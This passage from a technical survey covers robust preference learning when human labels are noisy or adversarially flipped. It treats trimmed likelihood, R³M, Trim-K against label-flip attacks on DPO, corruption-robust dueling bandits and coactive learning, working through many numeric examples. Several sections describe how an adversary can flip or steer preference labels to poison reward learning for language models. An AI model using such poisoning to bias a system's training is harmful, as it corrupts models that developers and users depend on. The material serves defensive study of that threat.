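The fourth root instead comes from estimating a slope. To search the confidence set, the algorithm needs the rate at which the best policy's value changes with the reward weights, but the reinforcement learning routine returns only the value, with an error f of about √η. Estimating the slope from values at two points a distance h apart adds an error of about f/h, and smoothing over that distance adds about h. The best choice, h = √f, leaves an error of about √f, or η^(1/4). Mandal and colleagues therefore built a routine that also returns its policy's average features, which give the slope directly and bring the error back to √η. The fourth root is thus a limit of the first algorithm, which may also have to run its routine about d⁵/η³ times, or ten trillion times with d = 100 features and η = 0.1.

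The conditions are also stricter than they look. The uniform bound requires ω to be at least 5η. If each feature list has a Euclidean length of at most 1, the difference between any two has a length of at most 2. With d features, the variance in the weakest direction is therefore at most 4/d, which limits η to 0.8/d. With 100 features, the theorem covers at most 80 altered comparisons out of 10,000. Covering 1,000 would require eight features or fewer.

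The confidence set has a similar problem. Its theoretical width is at least 6η√d for single answers, measured in average log-likelihood per label. Even a reward of zero for every output falls short of a perfect fit by only log 2, or 0.69. With 100 features (d = 100), the set therefore contains the zero reward whenever η exceeds about 1.2%, and pessimism then provides no basis for preferring any output. To use the method, a developer would have to choose a narrower set and give up the guarantee. Mandal and colleagues have run only preliminary simulations, in a grid world, and list fine-tuning language models as future work.

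### An error term for every comparison

Trimming either keeps a label or drops it. Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, propose a gradual alternative called R³M. It gives comparison i an error term c_i and assumes that the output marked as better wins with probability

σ(z_i + c_i),

where z_i is its latent reward minus that of the other output. Training fits the reward and the error terms together and charges a penalty of λ|c_i| for each term, so that a term differs from zero only if it improves the fit enough. The best value for a given reward is

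c_i = max(log(1/λ − 1) − z_i, 0).

A comparison therefore gets an error term whenever the model gives its label a probability below 1 − λ. Under the ordinary logistic loss, a label pulls on the reward difference with strength σ(−z), which approaches 1 as the model contradicts the label more strongly. R³M caps this strength at λ. With λ = 0.2, a label that the model contradicts by 3 (z = −3) gets an error term of 4.4 and pulls with strength 0.2 instead of 0.95.

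The cap also weakens faithful votes for the worse output. If the true difference on a pair is 1 and every label is faithful, R³M with λ = 0.2 learns a difference of 2.5, even with unlimited data. With λ = 0.9 it learns the correct value, but the cap then reduces a wrong label's pull only from 0.95 to 0.90. No single λ can remove the effect of gross errors without weakening some faithful labels.

Bukharin and colleagues prove a guarantee for a finite number M of prompt-answer combinations with bounded rewards. It assumes that at most J comparisons have a true error term other than zero and that none of these terms exceeds a fixed size. With high probability, the average squared error in the learned reward differences, taken over the data, is then at most

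(4/γ²) · (4J/n + C·M/n),

where C is a constant and γ also allows for the largest error term. If J stays below M, the error shrinks as fast as with clean data, and it still vanishes if J grows more slowly than n. If J is a fixed share η of the data, a squared error proportional to η remains, so the error itself is again proportional to √η. Since γ is at most 1/4, the remaining part of the bound is at least 256η.

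The guarantee supports R³M less than it appears to. It holds for one value of the penalty, λ = 1 in the formulas above. The pull of a label is always below 1, so at this value any nonzero error term would add more to the penalty than it takes off the loss, and all the error terms come out as zero. R³M is then the same as ordinary maximum likelihood, and the theorem applies equally to a learner that makes no allowance for errors. The theorem also assumes that the error terms are fixed before people answer, so it does not cover an adversary who reads the answers and then decides which to reverse.

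The experiments use smaller penalties, for which the method does differ. Bukharin and colleagues trained three simulated robots on labels with several kinds of error and measured performance as a share of what training on the true reward achieves. R³M beat the ordinary loss in every condition but one. The hardest test reversed the labels of the clearest pairs, up to a quarter of each batch. With a quarter reversed, R³M raised the score from 0.09 to 0.21 for one robot and from 0.21 to 0.26 for another, but both methods had largely failed.

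Some of the largest gains came where no label was wrong in this sense. When answers followed a Bradley-Terry model with all rewards divided by 2, the score of a one-legged hopping robot rose from 0.41 to 0.65. The ordinary loss fits such answers exactly, apart from the scale of the rewards, so the gain must have come from something other than removing errors. Bukharin and colleagues also used the true reward to choose the settings for both methods, and a developer would not have that reward.

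They then combined R³M with DPO and fine-tuned Llama-2 7B on two unaltered datasets of human preferences. The language model Claude 3 Sonnet judged the answers to 800 prompts per task. R³M beat the starting model 64.1% of the time in dialogue and 62.1% in summarisation, compared with 59.9% and 57.7% for DPO. It still did better than DPO when they flipped labels at random. The fitted error terms were above zero for 1.2% of the dialogue pairs and 10.8% of the summary pairs. Bukharin and colleagues take this as a sign that the summarisation data contain more labelling errors. Claude 3 did agree less often with the labels flagged this way, but the share of flagged pairs depends on λ and is not an estimate of the error rate.

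### Removing the pairs where a flip would matter most

Trimmed likelihood and R³M both evaluate a label by how well it fits the learned reward, which the attack has already influenced. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, avoid this problem by choosing what to remove without using the labels.

Their idea rests on a property of DPO with a log-linear policy. Let v = φ(y⁺) − φ(y⁻) be the difference in features between the two answers. The gradient of the loss, which determines the next training step, is −σ(−z)βv for the original label and σ(z)βv for the reversed one. Because σ(z) + σ(−z) = 1, turning the label round always shifts the gradient by

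βv,

whatever the current policy. The length of this shift, β‖v‖, measures how much a flip of that pair could matter. It is the same for both possible labels, so the developer can compute it before training and without knowing whom to trust.

Trim-K removes the K pairs with the highest scores, where K is the largest number of flips the developer wants to guard against, or ηn. Soft-Trim-K keeps every pair but gives those K pairs less weight, with the least weight for the highest score. Neither method is designed to identify which labels are wrong.

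Let S be the average score of the removed pairs and h the highest score among those that remain. Yang and colleagues prove that, for any attack with at most K flips, the gradient that Trim-K follows differs from that of DPO on the complete, unaltered data by at most

(K/n)(h + S) + Kh/(n − K).

The part before the plus sign is the bias that the defence introduces even if nobody attacks, because the remaining pairs differ from the full set. The last part comes from the K flipped labels that survive among the remaining pairs. If training stays within a bounded region, the learned parameters differ by at most this sum divided by μ, the smallest curvature of the loss over the directions that training can change.

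The formula alone does not show that trimming helps. Suppose n = 10,000, K = 1,000, S = 1.5 and h = 1. The defence bias is at most 0.25 and the surviving attack at most 0.11, so the bound for Trim-K is 0.36. Without any defence, K flips can shift DPO's gradient by at most KS/n = 0.15, which is always less than the Trim-K bound. Trimming has the better worst case only if its actual bias is well below its limit, in this example below 0.04. Yang and colleagues say that the bound cannot be used to rank methods.

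Dividing by μ loosens the bound further. With 384 features of bounded length and β = 1, as in the paper's main experiment, μ is at most 1/384 if the data vary in every direction.

That experiment used 160,000 pairs from Stanford Human Preferences, a dataset built from Reddit. A small frozen language model supplied the features, and training adjusted only one weight per feature. Yang and colleagues flipped 30% of the labels, which they describe as a severe stress test, in one of three ways: at random, on the pairs with the highest scores, or to steer training towards a policy the attacker chose. They then measured the KL divergence from the policy that DPO learns on the original labels. Lower values are better. "Penalty" means a term added to the loss to discourage moving away from the starting parameters.

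| Method | No attack | Random flips | Flips on the highest-scoring pairs | Flips towards a chosen policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| DPO with penalty | 0.069 | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trim-K | 0 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Trim-K with penalty | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| Soft-Trim-K | 0 | 0.037 | 0.064 | 0.320 |
| rDPO | 0 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| WDPO | 0.096 | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.103 |

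In the column without an attack, K in Trim-K and the flip rate in rDPO were set to zero, so both methods were identical to DPO.

Trim-K works very well against flips on the highest-scoring pairs because it removes all of them. Against the steered attack, it does worse than no defence. The pairs it removed contained only 42% of the flipped labels, so trimming lowered the share of flipped labels only from 30% to 25% while discarding many unflipped labels. The penalty accounts for most of the improvement in the steered-attack column, and trimming adds a little. rDPO is by far the best method for random flips and the worst for steered ones, since it amplifies whichever direction the recorded votes favour.

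WDPO, a method for data collected from a different population than the system's users, has the lowest value in the last column, but its value is nearly the same in every column, including the one without an attack. Like the penalty, it discourages large changes from the starting point, which limits what the policy can learn from honest labels as well as false ones. The measure does not show whether any of these policies gives better answers. The original labels presumably contain errors, and a method that corrected them would score worse.

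The harm from trimming is clearest when nobody attacks. On unaltered data with K set to 30% of the pairs, the divergence was 0.018 for Trim-K and 0.007 for Soft-Trim-K. Flipped labels do the most harm on pairs whose answers differ most, but honest labels on those pairs are also among the most informative about the reward weights. If 1,000 of 10,000 pairs differ in length and have the highest scores, Trim-K with K = 1,000 removes all of them. This prevents an adversary from giving the weight on length the wrong sign, but it also removes the data the learner needs to find the right sign.

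This drawback is harder to justify when the attack is smaller. Yang and colleagues repeated the steered attack on samples of 6,000 pairs from three datasets. With 20% or 30% of the labels flipped, trimming with a penalty beat DPO on all three. With 5% flipped, the penalty did more harm than the attack, and on the Reddit data it doubled the divergence from 0.015 to 0.030.

The theory also covers only log-linear policies. In a neural network, the shift caused by a flipped label changes during training, so scores computed at the start become outdated. In a test with a small network and 30% of labels flipped, the divergence was 0.141 with the penalty alone, 0.115 with trimming added, and 0.106 when Yang and colleagues recomputed the scores every 500 steps. Trimming without a penalty again did worse than plain DPO.

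### When random flips and chosen changes occur together

Real data can contain both kinds of error. If random flips come first and an adversary then edits the records, the flips have already shrunk each faithful advantage by the signal factor s, so the adversary can hide more. The recorded win rate is

q = 1/2 + s(p − 1/2) ± (up to η),

and an even split can hide any faithful rate within η/s of one half. Suppose that in the running example the 2,000 coin flips are accidental and someone chose the 1,000 reversals. Then s = 0.8 and η = 0.1, and the adversary can hide faithful win rates of up to 62.5% instead of 60%. If random flips alone had reduced s to 0.2, the same adversary could hide any preference at all.

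The order of the adversary's changes and the random flips matters. If the flips come second, for example through faulty recording, they shrink the adversary's changes along with everything else. The hidden range remains η, and the flips only raise the number of labels needed by a factor of about 1/s².

A learner could in principle use the noisy-label likelihood to handle random errors and trimming to handle labels chosen to mislead. The theorems of Mandal and colleagues do not cover this combination, because they assume that every unaltered label follows the Bradley-Terry model. Counting the random errors as part of η satisfies that assumption. In the running example, where about 2,000 labels differ from the faithful answer, this means setting η to 0.2 and accepting a floor about twice as high.

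### What a wrong value of η costs

All these methods except R³M take η or K as an input, and a developer cannot estimate either from the labels, because an attacked dataset can look exactly like an honest one. The next table shows what trimmed likelihood learns with unlimited data if every pair has a true reward difference of 1 along the same feature. In the last column, an adversary has flipped 10% of all labels, all of which had favored the better output.

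| Share of labels trimmed | Learned difference, no attack | Learned difference, 10% turned round |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.54 |
| 5% | 1.21 | 0.68 |
| 10% | 1.46 | 0.85 |
| 20% | 2.36 | 1.32 |

Trimming too little leaves false votes in the data, while trimming too much removes honest votes for the worse output and so exaggerates the learned difference. On unattacked data, trimming more than 27% removes all of these honest votes, and the learned difference then has no limit. Even trimming the correct share does not recover the true value, because it cannot restore the honest votes that the false ones replaced.

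Trim-K's guarantee no longer holds if K is below the true number of flips, but raising K above that number discards more honest pairs. Yang and colleagues varied K while keeping a steered attack on 20% of the labels fixed. With the penalty, K made little difference. On the Reddit data, the divergence fell from 0.039 with nothing trimmed to 0.036 with 32% trimmed. Without the penalty, it rose from 0.074 to 0.089, so the larger K did more harm even though it was formally safer. Yang and colleagues could also choose K by comparing each policy with one trained on the original labels, but someone defending against a real attack would not have those labels.

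A defensible limit on η has to be based on how the data were collected. One hostile annotator controls 10% of the data if ten people each label 1,000 pairs, but only 0.1% if 1,000 people each label ten. Assigning pairs at random also prevents that person from choosing which pairs to corrupt, which makes the attack weaker than the one in the adversarial model. Using many annotators and assigning pairs at random don't limit an intruder who can edit the finished database, but a developer can guard against that by keeping a protected copy of the original labels.

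## Choose comparisons while learning when some answers mislead

The methods so far learn from existing comparisons. A system in use can instead choose its own, for example by showing a user two responses and asking which one they prefer. This lets it fill gaps in its data, but a false answer from the user can then also influence which comparisons it collects next.

### The dueling bandit

The standard model of this situation is the dueling bandit, named after the "one-armed bandit", or slot machine. In each of T rounds, the learner sees a context, such as a prompt, picks two options a and b, and learns which one the person prefers. The person has to put up with both options, so both count towards the regret:

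regret = sum over rounds of (2r(best) − r(a) − r(b)).

Suppose three options have rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0. Compared with showing the best option twice, showing the two worse ones loses 1.5 in reward, and showing the best with the worst loses 1. But showing the best one twice reveals nothing, so the learner has to keep giving up reward for information until it is sure enough which option is best. As it improves, the options it pairs become closer in reward, and near ties take many comparisons to decide.

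### How a false answer steers later questions

Suppose A is better than B by 1 and wins 73% of faithful comparisons. A learner compares them ten times and then shows only the winner. If A gets seven votes and an adversary flips three of them, B wins six to four. The learner then shows B twice in each of the remaining 9,990 rounds, for a regret of about 20,000. In a fixed dataset of 10,000 comparisons between A and B, the same three flips would lower A's recorded win rate by 0.03 percentage points.

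More careful learners keep exploring. Many use optimism, which means keeping a confidence set of all reward functions that fit the answers so far and choosing the options that score highest under the most favourable of them. An option the learner knows little about can score highly under one of these functions, so the learner tries it and learns more about it.

However, the usual confidence set accounts only for random variation in the answers. Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, point out that false answers can shift the set until it no longer contains the true reward. An optimistic algorithm may then favour the wrong options for many rounds. If ω is the total error in the answer probabilities, regret can reach the order of ω√T, whereas a better algorithm would add only about ω to the regret expected without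 false answers. With T = 10,000 and ω = 50, these terms are 5,000 and 50, ignoring constants. Shi and colleagues take the central step of this argument from earlier work on bandits with numerical rewards.

### Giving uncertain comparisons less weight

Di, He and Gu (2024), in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback*, limit how far any single answer can move the learner. Their adversary sees each pair and the person's faithful answer, and may flip up to C answers in total. Rewards are linear, r = w·φ, with feature lists of length at most 1 and reward weights of length at most B. Each round has four steps:

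1. The learner estimates w from all earlier answers by maximum likelihood, counting each comparison with a weight g between 0 and 1.
2. For every possible pair, with feature difference x = φ(a) − φ(b), it computes the uncertainty √(xᵀV⁻¹x). The matrix V = I/B² + γ·Σ gᵢxᵢxᵢᵀ adds up the evidence collected so far in each direction. Here I is the identity matrix, and γ is the smallest slope of σ over the reward differences that can occur.
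3. It shows the pair with the highest estimated total reward plus a bonus proportional to the uncertainty.
4. It gives the new comparison the weight g = min(1, α/uncertainty), where α is a constant chosen in advance.

Suppose the learner has asked often about accuracy and rarely about length, so that V is 100 in the direction of accuracy and 1 in the direction of length. A pair that differs by one unit of accuracy has an uncertainty of 0.1, and one that differs by one unit of length has an uncertainty of 1. With α = 0.1, the accuracy comparison counts fully and the length comparison counts one tenth as much. A flipped answer can then move the estimated weight on length by at most 0.1, compared with 1 if every comparison counted fully.

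A false answer moves the estimate by at most α, measured relative to the uncertainty in each direction, so C false answers move it by at most αC. Di and colleagues set α = √d/(C√γ), where d is the number of features. This makes αC equal to √(d/γ), which is about as large as the error from chance alone, so the learner's confidence set has to grow only slightly to allow for the adversary.

The weight depends on the pair, not the answer. Like Trim-K, the method doesn't try to identify false answers, so honest answers in uncertain directions lose influence too. But it keeps those pairs, and new comparisons in the same direction get more weight as evidence accumulates.

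### What C false answers cost

Di and colleagues prove that with high probability, and leaving out logarithmic factors, regret is at most of the order of

d√T/γ + dC/γ.

The √T term would be there even if every answer were honest. The C term comes from the rounds in which the learner gave a comparison less than full weight and so learned less from it. The two terms are equal when C = √T, so in 10,000 rounds, up to 100 false answers at most double the bound.

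If an adversary chose the 1,000 reversals in the running example, the term with C would be ten times the other term. With five features and rewards between −1 and 1, γ is about 0.105, so dC/γ is about 48,000. A learner that showed the worst option twice in every round would lose only 40,000, so the theorem guarantees nothing in this case.

A lower bound of the same order shows that no algorithm can do much better for every choice of σ. In an example that shows where dC comes from, one of d options has a reward of 1/4, the rest have 0, and σ is a straight line on which the best option wins 75% of faithful comparisons. The adversary flips a third of that option's wins, so that it wins only half the time, and stops after C comparisons involving that option.

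With 20 options and C = 100, at most ten options can have been in 100 or more comparisons after 500 rounds, because each round compares only two. If the best option is one of the others, the learner has learned nothing about it from the answers and has already lost at least 200.

The algorithm needs C to set α. If C is unknown, the developer picks a tolerance C̄ instead. The bound holds with C̄ in place of C as long as C stays below C̄, but if C exceeds C̄, regret may grow in proportion to T. Setting C̄ = √T does not change the order of the bound. Di and colleagues cite an earlier proof that √T is about the limit. If C is of a higher order than √T and the adversary sees each choice, no algorithm that is near-optimal without an attack can keep its regret below the order of T.

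If rewards may lie between −5 and 5, the factor 1/γ is about 22,000. Di and colleagues therefore give a second algorithm for the logistic σ, which estimates the slope at each pair instead of assuming the smallest slope. Near a tie the slope is about 1/4, and good learners mostly compare nearly tied pairs. The √T term of the bound becomes dB^1.5·√T, without γ. The C term keeps its factor of 1/γ, because the adversary can wait for very one-sided pairs.

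The new bound also contains a fixed term of about d²B²/γ², which is 12 billion for B = 5 and a single feature. Because of this term, the new bound is smaller than the old one only after about 300 billion rounds, leaving out constants.

### Errors that shrink as people find out what they like

An adversary who can flip any answer is a pessimistic model of an ordinary user. People often don't know exactly what they want from a new service and find out by using it. Cheng, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Imperfect Human Feedback*, describe this with errors that shrink over time. In round t, the person picks a over b with probability

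σ(r(a) − r(b) + c_t), where |c_t| ≤ constant · t^(ρ−1)

and ρ lies between 0 and 1. With ρ = 0.75 and a constant of 1, the error can be as large as 1 in the first round, 0.18 in round 1,000 and 0.1 in round 10,000. It distorts how large the difference seems, but it does not dictate the answer. The assumption doesn't describe a tired annotator, whose errors grow, or a service on which beginners keep replacing experienced users.

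The total error is at most of the order of T^ρ, and Cheng and colleagues prove that the best achievable regret is of the order of

d · max(√T, T^ρ),

where d is the number of dimensions in which options can vary. Up to ρ = 0.5, the errors do not change the rate. With ρ = 0.75 and T = 10,000, T^ρ is 1,000 and √T is 100. The bound of Di and colleagues depends on C in the same way, so it seems that learning is no easier when errors shrink. Cheng and colleagues call this only a hint, because the two settings differ.

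The reason is that a learner depends on ever smaller differences as it approaches the best option. In a simplified version of the proof, an option is a number a between −0.224 and 0.224, and its reward is θa − a²/2, where θ is either 0.224 or −0.224. The best option is a = θ. When the learner compares options a and b, the answer can reveal the sign of θ only through the term θ(a − b), which never exceeds 0.1 in size. With ρ = 0.75, the permitted error stays at 0.1 or more for all 10,000 rounds, so it can cancel this term every time. Averaged over the two possible signs, each option the learner shows then falls short of the best by at least 0.025. With two options per round, the total shortfall is at least 0.05 per round, or 500 over all rounds.

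RoSMID, the algorithm that matches the bound, keeps one current option, compares it with a nearby one in a random direction, and uses the answer to take a small step towards higher reward. It does not estimate reward weights. Di and colleagues' weighting reduces an answer's influence only where the learner knows little, whereas RoSMID shortens every step, making its length proportional to 1/T^max(0.5, ρ). With T = 10,000 rounds, steps are ten times shorter at ρ = 0.75 than at ρ = 0.5.

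The gradient method suits large, continuous sets of options, such as items that a recommender system represents as vectors. It works without a formula for the reward, as long as the reward curves downwards around a single peak, and without searching through all pairs. But it needs ρ to set its step length.

If ρ is unknown, making the method tolerate more error can increase its regret when there are no errors. Suppose the steps are proportional to T^(−a), with a of at least 0.5. For a total error of T^ρ, even one that does not shrink over time, Cheng and colleagues' bound then keeps regret below the order of T only if ρ is below (1 + a)/2. Raising that limit from 0.75 to 0.8 requires a = 0.6 instead of 0.5. Regret can then grow at least as fast as T^0.6 even without any errors. For 10,000 rounds, T^0.6 is 251, compared with 100 for √T.

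Cheng and colleagues also ran simulations with 100,000 rounds and five dimensions. When RoSMID was given ρ, its regret grew more slowly than T^ρ, as the theorem predicts. When the algorithms were not given ρ, a heuristic called Sparring, which has no guarantee for this setting, did about as well as RoSMID.

### Several sources that each deviate a little

Developers often collect several answers to the same comparison, from annotators, experts or other models. Shi and colleagues study how much this helps when every source is somewhat wrong. In each of T episodes, the learner's policy carries out a task, and M sources independently compare the result with that of a fixed reference policy. The gaps between each source's answer probabilities and the faithful ones may add up to at most ω, the source's deviation budget, over all episodes. Regret here means the shortfall in the probability of beating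 the reference policy, not in reward.

Shi and colleagues' algorithm also gives less weight to uncertain comparisons. If the learner knows how its actions affect the environment, its regret is on the order of √(T/M) + ω, ignoring logarithmic factors and a factor that depends on the number of features. The table shows this sum for 10,000 episodes.

| Sources M | √(T/M) | Sum for ω = 50 | Sum for ω = 500 |
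|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 150 | 600 |
| 4 | 50 | 100 | 550 |
| 25 | 20 | 70 | 520 |
| 100 | 10 | 60 | 510 |

More sources reduce the scatter in the answers but not ω, because all of them may deviate in the same direction. The gains largely stop once √(T/M) falls below ω, which for ω = 50 happens at four sources. Extra sources also judge the same results, so they add no information about the environment. If the learner has to find out how the environment works, the bound has another term that grows with √T and does not depend on M.

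An example shows why no algorithm can avoid a loss proportional to ω. The learner has two actions. One beats the reference with probability 1/2 + Δ and the other with probability 1/2, but every source answers every comparison by flipping a fair coin. A source then deviates only when the learner takes the better action, by Δ each time, so its total deviation is at most TΔ. Setting Δ = ω/T keeps that total within the budget.

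With 10,000 episodes and ω = 500, the hidden advantage is 0.05 per episode. The answers look the same whichever action is better, so if both cases are equally likely, any learner takes the worse action in half the episodes on average. Its expected loss is therefore 0.05 × 5,000 = 250, even with a thousand sources. If ω grows in proportion to T, the average loss per episode never shrinks, similar to the error floor for fixed datasets.

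A deviation budget gives a needlessly loose bound when errors are purely random. In the running example, the errors lower a faithful win rate of 73% to 64%. If every comparison had this drop, ω would be about 920 over 10,000 episodes, and the bound would allow regret of that order. A learner that models the errors with a flip rate should still find the best option. The budget is more useful for errors with no known pattern.

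The algorithm needs an upper limit on the deviation ω, and its guarantee fails if the true value is higher. Shi and colleagues suggest √(T/M) as a default for T episodes and M sources, since it does not change the order of the bound. This limit shrinks as sources are added. Over 10,000 episodes, it is 100 for one source but only 10 for a hundred.

### An earlier dataset from a rater of unknown competence

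Learning rarely starts from nothing. A developer may have an older set of comparisons from one rater and the budget for some new questions. Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback*, describe the rater's competence with two numbers. The rater has their own idea ŵ of the true reward weights w, drawn from a normal distribution around w with a standard deviation of 1/λ for each weight. They prefer A to B with probability

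σ(β · ŵ·(φ(A) − φ(B))).

The number β describes how deliberate the rater is. As in BoRaEM, it is 0 for someone who guesses. The number λ describes how much the rater knows. If the true weight on length is −1, the probability that the rater wrongly likes length is 2% when λ = 2 and 16% when λ = 1.

The learner uses the old comparisons to form a probability distribution over the reward weights and how the environment works. For each new question, it draws two sets of values from this distribution, works out the best policy for each, runs both policies and asks which result is better. New questions therefore concentrate on cases where plausible reward weights still lead to different policies. Only the final policy counts towards the regret, so poor choices made while learning don't add to it.

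Exact draws are usually too hard to compute. Agnihotri and colleagues instead refit the model to a random part of the data, keeping each old comparison with 60% probability and each new one with 75%, and randomly shift the starting assumptions.

They prove a bound on the final policy's regret that falls to zero as the number of new questions grows, whatever the value of λ. This is hard to reconcile with the model if the same rater answers the new questions, as the paper describes, because all the answers then depend on ŵ, and no number of them reveals how far ŵ is from w. The bound seems to hold only if the new answers reflect the true weights.

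In two simulated control tasks, regret was lower when the rater was more deliberate or more knowledgeable, and a larger dataset helped even with a mediocre rater. The method also beat two other algorithms, but one of them was given none of the old comparisons, so beating that one does not show which method uses old data better.

The practical algorithm takes λ and β as inputs, although the rater's competence may be unknown. Repeated comparisons can help estimate β, but estimating λ requires known answers or other raters. Asking several people also reduces the error if their misjudgements are independent. For example, averaging the weights of four raters with λ = 2 would lower the standard deviation from 0.5 to 0.25, but it would stay at 0.5 if all four had learned the same wrong rule from the same instructions.

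## Learn from corrections that do not always improve the answer

A person can also give feedback by changing the output they were shown, as when someone edits a draft before sending it. Shivaswamy and Joachims (2012), in *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning*, developed a theory of learning from such corrections. In coactive learning, the system proposes one output and the user supplies the one to compare it with, whereas a dueling bandit algorithm chooses both.

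Users may correct an output without meaning to. If a search engine shows documents A, B, C and D, and someone clicks on B and D, the engine can infer that this person would have preferred the order B, D, A, C, which is probably still not the best possible order. The theory therefore treats a correction only as a step towards the best output and measures how far each correction falls short of a useful step.

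### Measuring how much a correction helps

In round t, the system receives a request and shows an output y_t, and the user returns ȳ_t. Let U be the utility of an output to the user, which is its latent reward, and let y*_t be the best possible output. The feedback is strictly α-informative if

U(ȳ_t) − U(y_t) ≥ α · (U(y*_t) − U(y_t)),

where α is above 0 and at most 1. Each correction then closes at least a fraction α of the gap to the best output. To allow for corrections that do less, Shivaswamy and Joachims subtract a slack ξ_t ≥ 0 from the right-hand side:

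U(ȳ_t) − U(y_t) ≥ α · (U(y*_t) − U(y_t)) − ξ_t.

Suppose the system shows an output with a utility of 0.4, the best output has a utility of 1.0, and α = 0.25. The gap is 0.6, so a correction needs no slack if it raises the utility by at least 0.15.

| Utility of the returned output | Gain | Slack ξ | What the correction does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.15 | 0 | Improves the output enough |
| 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.05 | Improves it too little |
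| 0.40 (same output) | 0 | 0.15 | Shows no improvement |
| 0.30 | −0.10 | 0.25 | Points the wrong way |

With enough slack, the inequality holds for any correction, whether the user is careful or careless. The slack needed depends on α. With α = 0.1, the required gain is only 0.06, and the four slacks become 0, 0, 0.06 and 0.16.

A weaker version requires the gain only on average:

E[U(ȳ_t)] − U(y_t) ≥ α · (U(y*_t) − U(y_t)) − ξ̄_t.

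The expectation E averages over everything the user might return for this request and output. Individual corrections may make the output worse if others improve it enough to compensate.

### The preference perceptron

Shivaswamy and Joachims assume that utility is linear, U = w*·φ, with unknown weights w* and feature lists φ of length at most R. Their algorithm, the preference perceptron, starts with all weights at zero. In each round, it shows the output with the highest score w_t·φ, receives the correction and updates the weights:

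w_{t+1} = w_t + φ(ȳ_t) − φ(y_t).

Suppose a user makes a draft more accurate by 0.1 and shorter by 0.3. The weights on accuracy and length change from (0, 0) to (0.1, −0.3), so the system favours short drafts. If the user pads the next draft by 0.2 without making it more accurate, the weights become (0.1, −0.1). If the user returns a draft unchanged, the weights stay the same, so this feedback delays learning but does not move the weights in the wrong direction.

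The algorithm does not need α or the slack as inputs, and they appear only in the bound on its average regret per round. For the proof, let d_t = φ(ȳ_t) − φ(y_t) be the change in features in round t.

1. **The weights grow slowly.** Each update gives ‖w_{t+1}‖² = ‖w_t‖² + 2w_t·d_t + ‖d_t‖². The system showed the output that its own weights score highest, so w_t·d_t cannot be positive. Since d_t has length at most 2R, the squared length of the weights grows by at most 4R² per round. After T rounds, ‖w_{T+1}‖ ≤ 2R√T.
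2. **The weights add up the users' gains.** The final weights are the sum of all the changes d_t. Multiplying by the true weights gives w*·w_{T+1} = Σ(U(ȳ_t) − U(y_t)), the total gain from all corrections.
3. **Cauchy-Schwarz limits the total gain.** This inequality says that the product of two vectors is at most the product of their lengths, so the total gain is at most 2R‖w*‖√T. By the definition of slack, the total gain is also at least α times the total regret minus the total slack.

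Combining the two limits on the total gain and dividing by αT gives

average regret ≤ (1/(αT)) · Σξ_t + 2R‖w*‖/(α√T).

The term with √T is the loss due to learning. Since the total gain can grow no faster than √T, the average correction must improve the output less and less. If corrections keep closing a quarter of the gap, the gap must shrink too. With R = ‖w*‖ = 1 and α = 0.25, the loss due to learning is at most 0.8 per round after 100 rounds and 0.08 after 10,000.

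The part of the bound that contains ξ is the average slack divided by α, so it shrinks with more rounds only if the average slack does. For example, at α = 0.25, an average slack of 0.05 adds 0.2 to the bound, even after a million rounds.

No algorithm can improve on the rate 1/√T in general, even if users always return the best output. Shivaswamy and Joachims prove this with T requests that each depend on a different feature. For each request, the system chooses between two outputs, one worth 1/√T and the other −1/√T, and it can't use earlier feedback to work out which is better. In the worst case it always picks the wrong one and loses 2/√T per round, which matches the bound for α = 1.

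A system can also collect corrections and update only every k rounds, which multiplies the part of the bound that comes from learning by √k. Updating once per hundred corrections instead of after each one makes that part ten times as large, but it still shrinks at the same rate.

The first step of the proof fails if the user returns an output that the system scores higher than its own proposal, which can happen whenever the system cannot search every possible output. If the correction's score is at most δ higher than the proposal's, the squared length of the weights grows by at most 4R² + 2δ per round, and the part of the average regret that comes from learning still falls in proportion to 1/√T.

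### When errors leave a permanent loss

Whether bad corrections do lasting harm depends more on where they occur than on how many there are. Suppose that for the output with utility 0.4, 80% of corrections reach 0.55 and the other 20% fall to 0.3, at random. The average correction has a utility of

0.8 × 0.55 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.50.

The average gain is 0.1, one sixth of the gap, so the feedback is α-informative in expectation with α = 0.167 and no slack. After 10,000 rounds the bound is 0.12, up from 0.08 with α = 0.25. It now applies to the expected regret, and it still falls to zero with more rounds.

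Suppose the bad 20% all concern one kind of request, such as letters of complaint. The user always worsens these drafts from 0.4 to 0.3 and improves the others to 0.55. The average gain over all requests is still 0.1, but the definition takes the expectation for each request separately. Every letter of complaint therefore has a slack of 0.25 at α = 0.25. The slack averages 0.05 over all requests, which adds 0.2 to the bound no matter how long the system learns.

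The actual loss depends on what the requests have in common. If the weights learned from good corrections to other drafts also apply to letters of complaint, those letters may improve anyway. But if the letters depend on features of their own, corrections to other drafts can't fix the weights on those features. The errors are then a consistent bias, and each draft that stays at 0.4 loses 0.6, which is an average of 0.12 across all requests.

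Random errors can also leave a loss if they do not become smaller as the system improves. In the example with random errors, α stays at 0.167 only if a bad correction always costs one sixth of the current gap. Suppose it always costs 0.1 instead. When the gap has shrunk to g, the average gain is

0.8 × 0.25g − 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.2g − 0.02.

At a gap of 0.1, good and bad corrections cancel out. The feedback fits the definition with α = 0.2 and a slack of 0.02 in every round, so the bound levels off at 0.02/0.2 = 0.1.

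An example with two outputs shows that this loss can actually occur and is not just a weakness of the proof. Suppose output A has a utility of 1 and output B has a utility of 0. When the system shows B, the user changes it to A 40% of the time, and when it shows A, the user changes it to B 10% of the time. If a single feature distinguishes the outputs, one correction makes the perceptron switch. In the long run it shows A in 80% of rounds and B in 20%, so its average regret is 0.2. This matches the bound. With α = 0.4, each round in which the system shows A has a slack of 0.1, which gives 0.8 × 0.1/0.4 = 0.2.

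A learner that kept all the corrections and compared how often each change occurs could work out that A is better and always show it. The perceptron cannot do this because it takes a step of the same size after every correction.

### Clicks, films and robot arms

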